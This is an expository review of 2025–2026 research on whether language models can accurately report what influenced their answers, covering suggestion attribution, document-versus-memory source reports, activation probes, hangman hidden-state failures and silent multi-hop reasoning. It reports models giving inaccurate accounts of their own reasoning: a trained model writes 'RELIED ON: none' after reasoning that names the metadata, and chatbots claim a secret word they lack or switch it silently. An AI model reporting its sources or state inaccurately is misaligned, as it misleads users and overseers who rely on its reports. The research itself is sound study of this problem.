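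Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on 105 test questions from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model had named none of the influential suggestions. Afterwards it named 86% of them and wrongly named 14% of the others. Qwen3-14B rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.62 to 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50, so the gain came from the labels and not from practice at writing the line. Spelling out the counterfactual criterion in the instruction, without training, got Qwen3-8B only to 0.56.

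The score of 0.86 needs some qualification, because simply naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does nearly as well and requires no model. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, mainly because when a model gives a wrong answer that the user suggested, it has nearly always taken it from her. On the 1,708 questions, the rule scored higher than one of the CREDIT-trained DeepSeek models, by 0.87 to 0.80. But the user learns from it only that the model agrees with her, which she can already see.

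A harder test uses only the answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores exactly 0.50. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 on the test questions and from 0.52 to 0.74 on the larger set. The frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on the larger set, though they had no special training for the task. The trained models can therefore often distinguish a suggestion that decided the answer from one that happened to match it.

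This ability transfers only in part to kinds of information that were not in the training data. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers in question metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 on users who claimed to be experts, but rewording these prompts shrank the gains to 0.04 and 0.08. It barely improved on an answer key in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). When the system prompt contained a neutral note, the trained model followed wrong notes so consistently that it got only 1% of those questions right, yet it named the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer.

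Training only on users' suggestions lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either "your suggested answer" or nothing. Adding passages, tools and other AI systems to the training data fixed this. When a prompt contained two conflicting suggestions, full training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.64 to 0.75, but when the influential suggestion came from another AI system, the trained Qwen models named it in only 8–9% of cases. A general ability to detect influence should not depend this much on the source, so CREDIT seems to have taught something narrower, though more than a fixed phrase.

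### Acknowledgments that stay in the reasoning

A model can read its reasoning when it writes its answer, so training it to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning might also lead it to report that influence at the end. Zhou and colleagues tested this with verbalization fine-tuning, a method from earlier work by Turpin and colleagues. Where a suggestion had influenced the answer, they added a sentence to the reasoning saying so. They did not correct the final line.

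After this training, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions in its reasoning and 32% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. It named no influential suggestions in its final lines, where its balanced accuracy was 0.50.

Training on last lines that said "none" cannot explain why the model's last line failed to name influential suggestions. The training examples had kept the model's original last lines, which said "none" in 59% of the influential examples, so the training might have taught the model to deny what it had just acknowledged. But when the researchers repeated the training without counting the last line towards what the model learned, the reasoning scored 0.73 and the last line still named none of the 52 influential suggestions.

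Zhou and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but the training probably taught the model to write a certain sentence near the beginning of its response without teaching it to use that sentence at the end. The untrained model already wrote "none" almost every time, and it could continue to do so after training. As with Haiku's sums and its explanations of them, a model may learn to acknowledge an influence in its reasoning separately from learning to report it to the user. Applying CREDIT only to the part of the response after the reasoning was enough for Qwen3-8B to score 0.88.

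Even CREDIT did not always make the model's final report match its reasoning. The trained Qwen3-8B was asked which leader Ramón Mercader had assassinated, with metadata that gave Fidel Castro as the verified answer. It answered Leon Trotsky all four times without the metadata, but Castro with it. Its reasoning ended by naming the metadata tag as the source, but the answer shown to the user ended with "RELIED ON: none". Among responses whose reasoning included a draft of this line, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training.

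### Accurate attribution without introspection

Zhou and colleagues claim that CREDIT makes self-attribution more accurate, but explicitly do not claim that it produces introspection. A model could correctly identify which suggestions influenced it without introspection. If the question is obscure and the model's answer matches the user's suggestion, the model probably took the answer from the user. Someone who knew roughly what the model knows could make the same judgment.

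To test how accurate such a judgment could be, the researchers trained a classifier on only the question and the suggested answer to predict which adopted suggestions were influential. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen influential case above a randomly chosen non-influential one, so guessing gives 0.50. The classifier reached 0.78, and adding the model's own attribution line raised this to 0.87. The line therefore contained some information that the classifier had not extracted from the text. But when they also gave the classifier a label for whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91, and the line then added only 0.03. Much of what the line contributes may be the model's knowledge of trivia, which an equally well-informed observer would share.

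The trained model's mistakes suggest that it is estimating how it would have answered without the suggestion. In 48 of 50 false attributions that human annotators examined, it would have given the same answer anyway. One of these was the Monopoly question, where the trained model claimed it would not have answered 32 without the suggestion. When its answer agreed with the suggestion, it made a false attribution 40% of the time if three of the four counterfactual answers matched, but only 16% of the time if all four did. It also missed influential suggestions more often when one of the four matched than when none did. The *Dallas* question was an omission of the more common kind. None of the four matched, and the trained model still wrote "none" after its reasoning had concluded that the user was correct.

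A model can estimate its own answer in this way, as in Li and colleagues' hint task, without access to how the suggestion acted on this occasion. But familiarity with the answer would not explain all of the result. The researchers also asked the untrained Qwen3-8B whether it knew the answer to each question and used its confidence to predict influence. On answers that agreed with the suggestion, across 500 new questions, this method scored 0.66 and CREDIT scored 0.80.

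For a single suggestion, deleting it and asking again works better than either method. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one extra answer recovers their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but this is optimistic because the extra answer was one of the four used to set the label. Deleting and asking again becomes impractical when an answer draws on many documents or tool results, and a user usually cannot remove the system prompt.

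### Influence that a model registers but does not report

A model may have information about a suggestion's influence even when it does not attribute its answer to the suggestion. The acknowledgments in Qwen3-8B's reasoning distinguished influential from non-influential suggestions fairly well, but its final line did not distinguish them at all.

A model's activations may show whether a hint changed its answer even when its reasoning does not mention the hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of three small models answering multiple-choice questions with hints, excluding cases where the reasoning explicitly mentioned the hint. From activations recorded before a model wrote any reasoning, the classifiers predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82. From activations recorded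 after the reasoning, they distinguished answers that the hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it better than GPT-5-nano, a separate language model that was given the whole chain of thought.

In one set of tests on Qwen3-8B, a classifier was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning in identifying which option the hint favoured. Its accuracy fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin think this suggests that the model returns to the hint as it settles on an answer, without ever mentioning it in writing.

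The classifiers may be detecting the model's uncertainty rather than a record of the suggestion's influence. A model that is unsure of an answer is easier to sway, so a classifier could predict many of the switches from signs of uncertainty alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their classifiers rely on or whether those features help cause the switch.

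## Whether a model can tell if an answer came from a document or from memory

When people give a language model a document, such as a contract, a company policy or search results, the model can answer from the document or from memory. If the two agree, the answer looks the same either way. Deleting the document and asking again doesn't show which source the model used the first time, because it may give the same answer from memory even if it originally relied on the document.

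The source of an answer matters most when the document is newer than the model's training, or when the model has made something up. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) cites a case in which Air Canada was liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer. In the paper's version, the chatbot allows 90 days to claim a bereavement fare under a rule that never existed. A customer who doubts such an answer can ask the chatbot where it came from. The reply is a source report, a statement of whether the answer came from a document or from the model's own knowledge.

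### Three ways to produce a source report

A model might read the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", answer "Paris" when asked for the capital, and report that the answer came from the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev and colleagues investigate how the model arrives at that report.

The three hypotheses introduced earlier make different predictions. If the model re-reads the document, changing the document after the answer should change the report. If it judges the answer against its knowledge, the same answer should always get the same report. If it uses a trace left in the key-value cache, replacing the cached results for the question and answer should change the report even when the text stays the same.

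The researchers collected 155 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors, painters and similar subjects, and wrote four kinds of one-sentence documents for each fact. They told the model to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted the model's knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Afterwards they asked the model to give the source of its answer in one word, "context" or "knowledge". The table shows the answers and reports they expected for the question about France.

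| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with the Qwen models' written reasoning turned off. They kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report of its source. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except for OLMo-3-7B's runs with an irrelevant fact, where only 81–82% did, mainly because the model refused to answer. This filter lets the researchers attribute a changed report to their intervention on the model. But it also removes wrong reports before the experiment starts, so the results don't show how often a model's source reports are right.

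### Changing the document after the answer

In the first test, a model read the Tokyo sentence and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with the entries for the sentence about Ottawa, but kept everything the model had computed for the question and the answer. After that, they asked the model for the source of its answer. None of the four models changed any of its reports.

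The reverse test gave the same result. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory continued to report "knowledge" after the researchers replaced its irrelevant document with one that gave Paris as the capital. In all the runs with a replaced document, the model could quote the new text when asked, but its report did not reflect the change. The researchers repeated the tests with Wikipedia paragraphs from the DynamicQA question set. At least 98.4% of the "context" reports stayed the same after the researchers removed the document, and inserting a document with the answer never produced a new "context" report.

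Re-reading therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The document may still have contributed to the report, because it was in the model's context while the model processed the question and wrote the answer.

### Transplanting the cached question and answer

To test for a trace, the researchers paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. In one run, the model was given the Paris sentence and reported "context". In the other, it was given the sentence about snow and reported "knowledge". All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so every later token had the same position in both runs, and the researchers could copy cached results from one run into the other.

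The researchers copied the cache for the question and answer from the Paris run into the snow run. The prompt still contained the sentence about snow and the answer was still "Paris", but the model now reported "context" as its source. After the opposite transplant, the model reported that it had answered from its own knowledge, even though the Paris sentence was in its prompt. In all four models, every eligible report matched the run the cache came from. Transplants between runs of the same kind changed nothing. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2–100% of reports matched the run the cache came from.

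These transplants rule out the document and the answer as sufficient explanations for the report, since neither changed. Another test gives more striking evidence against the idea that the model judges its answer against its knowledge. The researchers took a run that had read the Tokyo sentence and answered "Tokyo", and replaced only the question's cache with one from a snow run. Qwen3-8B then always reported that "Tokyo" came from its own knowledge, although it knew that the capital was Paris. In 97.2% of cases, it did this while still able to read "Tokyo" from the document. OLMo-3-7B changed its report in 90.4% of these cases, OLMo-3.1-32B in 68.3%, and Qwen3-32B in only 25.8%. For the larger models, replacing the question's cache is often not enough to override the rest of the conversation.

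When the answers were identical, replacing only the question's cache changed 75–100% of reports in three of the four models, while replacing only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. So these models had computed much of what determined their reports before they began to answer. In OLMo-3.1-32B, however, replacing only the answer's cache removed 59% of "context" reports in one pairing, and replacing only the question's cache created just 30% in the reverse pairing.

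### Which part of the cache carries the report

A transplant changes thousands of numbers at once, most of which may be irrelevant to the report. To isolate a smaller part, the researchers averaged the cached values over the question or the answer at each layer. They then took the mean difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, and added or subtracted a multiple of it:

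$$d = \text{mean}\big(\bar{V}_{\text{supporting}} - \bar{V}_{\text{irrelevant}}\big), \qquad V' = V \pm \alpha\, d$$

Here $V$ is a cached value, $d$ is the fitted direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This method is called steering. In the two smaller models, the directions were fitted on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested on others, such as painters and composers.

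At a strength of 3, steering reversed 98.9–100% of reports for all four kinds of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At a strength of 1, which matches the average natural difference, steering had much less effect. After an irrelevant fact, it changed 42.6% of OLMo's "knowledge" reports to "context", but only 4.9% of Qwen's.

Because steering needs such a strong push, it may put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. To address this, the researchers took a run that reported one source and gave it the component of the other run's cache that lies along the fitted directions, in both the keys and the values. They kept this component at its natural size. The transfer changed 97.9% of OLMo's reports and 100% of Qwen's.

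They also did the opposite, transplanting the whole cache but restoring the original component along those directions. For a value vector $v_D$ from the donor run and $v_R$ from the recipient, with $u$ as the fitted direction scaled to length 1, this gives

$$v = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle u + \langle v_R, u\rangle u.$$

For keys, they used a rotation that preserves the vector's length. The transplant now changed only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's. The fitted directions made up about 12–16% of the squared difference between the two runs' values and 25–36% of the difference between their keys. Restoring other components with a comparable share of the difference left 100% and 94.7% of the changes in place. The fitted directions therefore account for nearly all of the effect on the report, and not merely because they capture a large part of the difference.

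The same directions also influence the answer if the researchers apply them earlier, while the model is answering. When they gave the models the Tokyo sentence and an instruction to use it, steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's value to the remembered one. When the instruction said the document might be wrong, steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's the other way. Random directions switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document, but at most 4.1% of answers in the other cases. Haiku's account of carrying the one had no known connection to the way it added, but here the state that shapes the report is linked to the state that selects the source.

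### Evidence available or evidence used

The trace might record that the document contained an answer to the question, or that the model took its answer from the document. In most of these runs, either both are true or neither is.

For the run with the Paris sentence, the researchers had checked that the model could name the capital without an informative document. The removal test from Zhou and colleagues' work on suggestions would therefore probably count the sentence as non-influential, yet the model reported "context". It may have copied "Paris" from the sentence, as instructed, in which case the report is true even if the sentence made no difference to the answer. Or it may have recalled Paris and detected that the sentence agreed. The trace appears early, while the model is still processing the question, which fits both possibilities. At that point the model could be detecting a relevant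 document or already selecting its source.

Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the Tokyo sentence and changing the instruction, so the model answered from the document in one run and from memory in the other. They fitted new directions to this contrast, corrected for the effect of the instruction itself, and applied them to the answer's cached values. At a strength of 3, the new directions removed the "context" report from 100% of Qwen's runs with a Tokyo-style document and 72.1% of OLMo's, but they almost never created a "context" report in Qwen. The answers also differed between the two instructions, so the directions may partly reflect the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris", and the researchers leave the question open.

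Whether a source report is introspection depends partly on what the internal state behind it records. The interventions provide good evidence that such a state causes the report. But if the state records only that an answer was available in the document, a report that the model *used* the document describes something the state doesn't record. That report will be wrong whenever the model ignored the document and answered from memory, even though the two agreed.

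The unedited runs also do not demonstrate privileged access, because anyone could reproduce every report in the table by checking whether the document contains the answer. The models evidently did not make that check at the end to produce their reports, since they kept to the same reports when the document changed. A model may still have inner access to a fact that observers can also see, as a person who blushes does.

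### When both sources give the same words

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines the case that the removal test cannot settle, in which a model receives a document it may already have seen in training and can produce the same text by reading or by remembering. Existing checks on whether an answer is faithful to a document look for contradictions between the two, but in this case there are none.

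Yu and colleagues looked for a difference in the activations of nine models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, rather than asking the models for a source report. Each model continued 250 Wikipedia passages, once with the passage in its context and once without. The researchers treated the half of the passages from before March 2017 as part of the training data, and the half from after February 2018 as new to the model. For each passage, they measured how far the context shifted the activations along one direction per layer, and trained a classifier on these shifts.

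The classifier distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.95. The best methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 0.55–0.60. Choosing new passages on topics similar to those of the old ones changed the scores by less than 0.06 in the three models tested, so topic does not explain most of the difference.

However, having seen a passage in training is only a proxy for answering from memory. A model may read the answer from a passage it saw in training, or recall facts that also appear in a passage it never saw. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish the source of any single answer. The labels are also doubtful, because these models came out in 2024 and may well have been trained on Wikipedia text written after February 2018. The classifier could partly be detecting the age of the passages. Its performance fell to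 chance (0.48–0.55) on another benchmark, where the training documents and the comparison documents came from different collections.

Brink and colleagues got cleaner labels by leaving the model only one source for each answer. They first tested whether a model could name an entity, such as a town or a person, without seeing a passage about it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Small classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B identified the source with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording revealed some but not most of the difference.

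This shows that activations carry a strong signal about the source when only one is available. But a classifier could get the same score by detecting whether the name was in the passage, so these results also don't distinguish the source the model used from the source that was available. To do that, researchers would need cases in which both sources were available and an independent way to tell which one the model used.

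### Telling its own words from the user's

A simpler question about sources is whether the user or the model introduced something into the conversation. Psychologists study a similar ability in people called reality monitoring, which is telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of it for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. In some trials a model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others it received only the first word and had to supply the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word was external or its own.

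When asked at once, all six models correctly identified every one of their own words, but they were less accurate on the words they had been given. In a version that spread the steps over several turns, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified all of the given words and Gemma 3 12B only 47.9%. Miscopying caused some of the errors, since a model that had written the wrong word was likely to misjudge its source. But spreading out the steps made Gemma 3 12B's source judgments worse even though it cut the share of words the model miscopied from 63.2% to 10.4%.

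In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. In half of the conditions, Ranjan and colleagues also told the model after each reply whether it was right. The table shows how often the models identified the source correctly, with the mean of the two rates added for comparison.

| | Words from the user | The model's own words | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
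| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

After the delay, the models identified the user's words more accurately than their own, reversing the earlier result. Without feedback, they tended to label all the words as external, which is correct for the user's words but wrong for their own. Feedback removed this bias on average but hardly changed mean accuracy (chance is 50%).

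The averages conceal large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished the sources by

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is how often it called its own words its own, $F$ is how often it said this of the user's words, and $z$ converts each rate to a standard scale. A score of zero means that the model cannot distinguish them. Without feedback most models were near zero, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones. Feedback on the shorter lists raised its score to 2.28. Its stated confidence became misleading, however, since it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, which means that it had some information about the source but systematically gave the wrong label.

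These failures are striking because the conversation records who wrote each word, so a program with the transcript, or a model that re-read it carefully, could look up the answer. Some of the errors may have happened because the researchers left the models' context length at the software's default. If a conversation ran past that limit, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of view. The researchers also tested lists of single words, not retrieved documents, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 are well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that a model will report its source as accurately after a long exchange as it does straight after answering. Afendulev and colleagues' dialogues were all shorter than 300 tokens, and the question about the source came immediately.

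### Asking an assistant where its answer came from

Someone who asks a document-reading assistant "Did you get that from the report I attached?" may expect it to go back and look. The cache experiments suggest that it may instead answer from a state left over from its first reading. A user who wants a check can ask for the exact sentence that supports the answer. In the experiments, models could often quote a document correctly even when it contradicted what they said about their source, so asking for a quotation can reveal a problem that asking about the source misses.

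The user then has to find the sentence in the original. After researchers deleted the document from Qwen3-32B's cache, the model still reproduced the missing text in 26.2% of cases by reconstructing it from its own answer. A real quotation shows that the document supports the answer, whether or not the model used the document. That is usually enough for someone who wants to know how long they have to claim a refund.

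One way to find out whether the assistant is using a document is to change a detail in a copy and ask the question again in a new conversation with that copy. If the answer changes to match, the assistant took that detail from the document, at least that time. Removing the document is less informative, because if the answer stays the same, the original answer could have come from either the document or memory.

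Software that estimates which passages an answer depended on has the same weakness. A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that it supports the answer but the model already had the fact in memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined four such tools, including ContextCite, which removes parts of the context and measures how the response changes. They compared each tool's ranking of passages before and after training the model on related material. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36–0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also built a test set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the training material and three from outside it, and found that the tools' scores could not separate the two kinds.

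A model can correctly report the source of its answer and still be wrong. Brink and colleagues found that models made up to 70% more errors when they answered from the wrong source, but they also made errors when they used the right one. For example, an assistant can correctly report that it took a deadline from the attached policy, but give the wrong date because it read the wrong line.

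## What happens to information the model never writes down

A document stays in the conversation, so a user can check a model's claims against it. The host in a game of hangman, however, must keep a secret word out of the conversation, and that word has to stay the same while the other player guesses its letters. In November 2025, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues asked three commercial chatbots to host a game (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026).

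ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, replied that it was thinking of a secret word and drew five blanks. It answered no when the user asked whether the word had an A in it. The user then asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation, and told the model to admit it if it didn't have one. GPT-5.1 replied that there was no word and that its earlier claim had been "role-play, not an actual stored state". Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a seven-letter word and put an A on the board, then also admitted that there was no word.

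Gemini 3 displays a summary of its hidden reasoning. In the first turn, the summary showed that Gemini had chosen GALAXY as the secret word, and it drew six blanks. The user guessed A, which occurs twice in GALAXY. But in the second turn, the secret word in the summary was JUNGLE, and Gemini told the user there was no A.

The admissions are weak evidence of self-insight, because the user's question indicated where to look and what to conclude. Anyone reading the conversation could have seen that it contained no word.

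### Why the word disappears

A chat model generates each reply from the text it receives. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. When Gemini received the guess, the remaining text did not contain the word GALAXY.

The researchers turn this into a proof. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the visible conversation before turn $t$, and $x_t$ the user's new message. A model with no other information draws its reply $y_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends only on these two:

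$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In hangman, the secret word determines the correct reply to each guess. Suppose the board has six blanks and the user guesses A. A host whose word is GALAXY must fill in the second and fourth letters, while a host whose word is JUNGLE must say there is no A. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so $\pi$ is the same too and cannot guarantee the right reply for both words. The key-value cache doesn't solve this, because once the reasoning is gone, the cache holds only results computed from the visible text.

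The proof has a gap, however. It assumes that the host might have chosen either word, but a host that always chose the same word would not need to store it. A model that arrived at "planet" every time it read the conversation could play perfectly without storing anything, and the player would still have to guess. This is plausible, because when the researchers asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reveal its word, its most frequent answer was "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python". The proof rules out only a host that chooses freely and then keeps to its choice.

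Models can also hold a word for a while before writing it. Anthropic gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found that the model had "rabbit" ready as a rhyme before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended in "green". But the model had to hold this plan for only one line before writing the word, whereas a model hosting hangman has to hold its secret word through several replies without writing it.

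### Testing whether there is a word

To test whether a model had a fixed word, Baldelli and colleagues used a simple program to play four turns against it, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates all fitted the board, and one of them was the revealed word. A model with a fixed word should say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

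The researchers also tested a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. They ran 50 rounds of each game for every combination of model and memory design. Without memory, the four models passed 2–12% of the hangman games and 2–26% of the diagnosis games. GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words in hangman but tended to reject every illness in the diagnosis game, including the one it revealed in the other branch.

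One remedy is to keep all the hidden reasoning from earlier turns. Another is to give the model a short private notes file. Either the model decides when to edit the file, or a separate step updates it after every reply, using that turn's hidden reasoning. The researchers compared these designs with existing memory tools such as Mem0, which extracts facts from a conversation and supplies them again later. The table shows the percentage of games two of the models passed, using the version of the notes file that the model rewrites in full.

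| Memory design | GPT-OSS-120B, hangman | GPT-OSS-120B, diagnosis | Qwen3-32B, hangman | Qwen3-32B, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 26 | 4 | 12 |
| Mem0 | 6 | 50 | 4 | 20 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82 | 54 | 94 | 16 |
| Notes, model decides when to edit | 72 | 50 | 12 | 14 |
| Notes, updated after every reply | 98 | 96 | 92 | 18 |

Mem0 didn't help in hangman because it saved the wrong things. In one game, it recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation. In the diagnosis game, however, Mem0 raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26% to 50%, so the researchers' conclusion that memory tools do no better than having no memory is too strong for that game. Perhaps a reminder of the symptoms led the model to the same illness each time.

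Qwen3-32B did badly at diagnosis under every design. It often named the illness during the conversation, which the researchers count as a failure, even when it had a place to store the secret.

### Whether hidden reasoning or notes solve the problem

Hidden reasoning helps only if the system keeps it. Gemini reasoned before both replies and still changed its word between them. Keeping all of the reasoning works much better, but it uses about ten times as much text as the notes, which usually stayed under 100 tokens.

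In hangman, a notes file works only if the model writes the word in it. Qwen3-32B passed only 12% of games when it had to decide when to edit its notes, compared with 92% when the system updated the notes after every reply.

The chatbots suggested their own remedies. Gemini offered to print a hash, a code computed from the word that would let the player check at the end that the word had not changed. But the model could not recover the word from the code, so it could still lose it. GPT-5.1 suggested writing the word in the chat behind spoiler formatting. The model could then read the word on every turn, so this should work as long as the player doesn't look.

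If the model has a notes file, it can truthfully say which word it has chosen, but only by reading a record that a developer could also read.

### The state containing Dallas

Some unwritten information is needed only until the model produces its next word. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would normally think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas", either because it has worked out the state internally or because it has memorised the answer to the whole question.

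Anthropic traced this example in Claude and found features for Dallas being in Texas, followed by features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this, since the question still mentioned Dallas. The model had evidently identified a state and used it to find the capital. But the method captures only part of the computation, so a memorised link could also have contributed to the original answer.

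If a user asked the model how it had found Austin, it would presumably reply that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This would be correct, unlike Haiku's account of carrying the one. But it would be no better evidence of introspection, because both are explanations people usually give, and this one happens to match what the model did.

### Knowing both facts and failing to join them

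A model that knows each fact separately often fails to combine them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B on real-world questions that required two to four facts. In 2,508 cases, the model correctly answered every question about the separate facts. It also got the combined question right in 1,214 of these cases, or 48%. It did so in 59% of cases that required two facts and 41% of those that required three or four.

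Real-world questions can't show how the model got its correct answers, because its training text may have already combined some of the facts involved. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts. For instance, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked it where Russ's spouse was born.

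They created 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the combined question as well as the separate facts, so that the models could learn to answer this kind of question. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the combined questions for these 243 chains. The models did well when they wrote out the middle step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall each fact.

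Storing the two facts in the wrong order does not seem to fully explain the model's failure. Order could matter because the model processes a question from the bottom layer to the top. If it can look up Hay's birthplace only in layer 10 but doesn't identify Hay as Russ's spouse until layer 20, it is too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training marriages into the lower layers and birthplaces into higher ones, and the model still failed.

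*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation. The researchers trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts, along with combined questions that used 95% of those facts. The models learned to answer new combined questions if the second fact had appeared in other combined questions during training, but they failed if they had seen that fact only by itself, however long training continued. The questions that Balesni and colleagues' models failed to answer were also ones whose second fact had appeared only by itself.

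This happens because of how a model learns a single fact, such as that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the model processes "Texas" and "capital", its lower layers retrieve Austin, and its upper layers only have to turn that result into a word. In the Dallas question, the lower layers retrieve Texas, so the upper layers must look up its capital. They never had to do this when the model learned the fact by itself, because they learned to treat the lower layers' result as an answer to put into words.

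Zhang and colleagues found support for this inside their models. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5, so the upper layers did little more than convert them. The formula fitted much less well for combined questions. They also compared the model's internal result for the middle item with its representation of the same item when read as a word. The cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The model had found the right item, but in a form that its usual lookup could not use.

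To fix this, the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The model then uses the same weights twice, so it can look up anything on the second pass that it can look up on the first. The similarity rose to 0.81. On the questions that the ordinary model could not answer, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to combined questions, and to 84% when both were. With real-world facts in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

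This account may also explain why large models can sometimes combine facts silently. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, a model learned the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python. It could then often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The model already knew who created Python, and that fact had probably appeared in many contexts in its training data, including some where the model had to work out that the subject was Python. Models could also combine invented facts with each other if the facts had appeared in the same training document or were together in the prompt.

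### How silent steps become possible

If models can learn to combine two facts silently, more training might let them combine longer chains. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested this by training small models on questions such as who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. With 20 relations to choose from, there are $20^k$ ways to build a chain of $k$ steps, and the training required grew steeply:

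| Steps | Combined questions in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

Accuracy was only 6.3% with half as many four-step questions. The number of possible combinations seems to cause most of the difficulty. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough to learn four-step chains. Teaching shorter chains before longer ones also substantially reduced the number of questions needed, but that number still grew with each step.

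In the four-step model, the intermediate people appeared in order, from the lower layers to the higher ones. Each silent step therefore uses some of the model's layers. Yao and colleagues give a theoretical argument that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a model with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of silent steps.

Models trained on ordinary text do not always work in this order. Liu and colleagues copied activations from various layers of Llama 3 8B into another prompt and recorded which names the model produced. For two-step questions that it answered correctly, the middle item became readable at about layer 5 on average, and the answer at about layer 10. But for four-step questions, the answer became readable at about layer 4, before the first middle item. The researchers suggest that the model recalls many associated facts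 at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select from them.

Their interventions suggest that this early recall influences the answer, more so in weaker models and on longer chains. In such cases, an explanation that listed the steps in order would be misleading, even if every step and the answer were correct, because the model would have partly guessed the conclusion before it had the premises.

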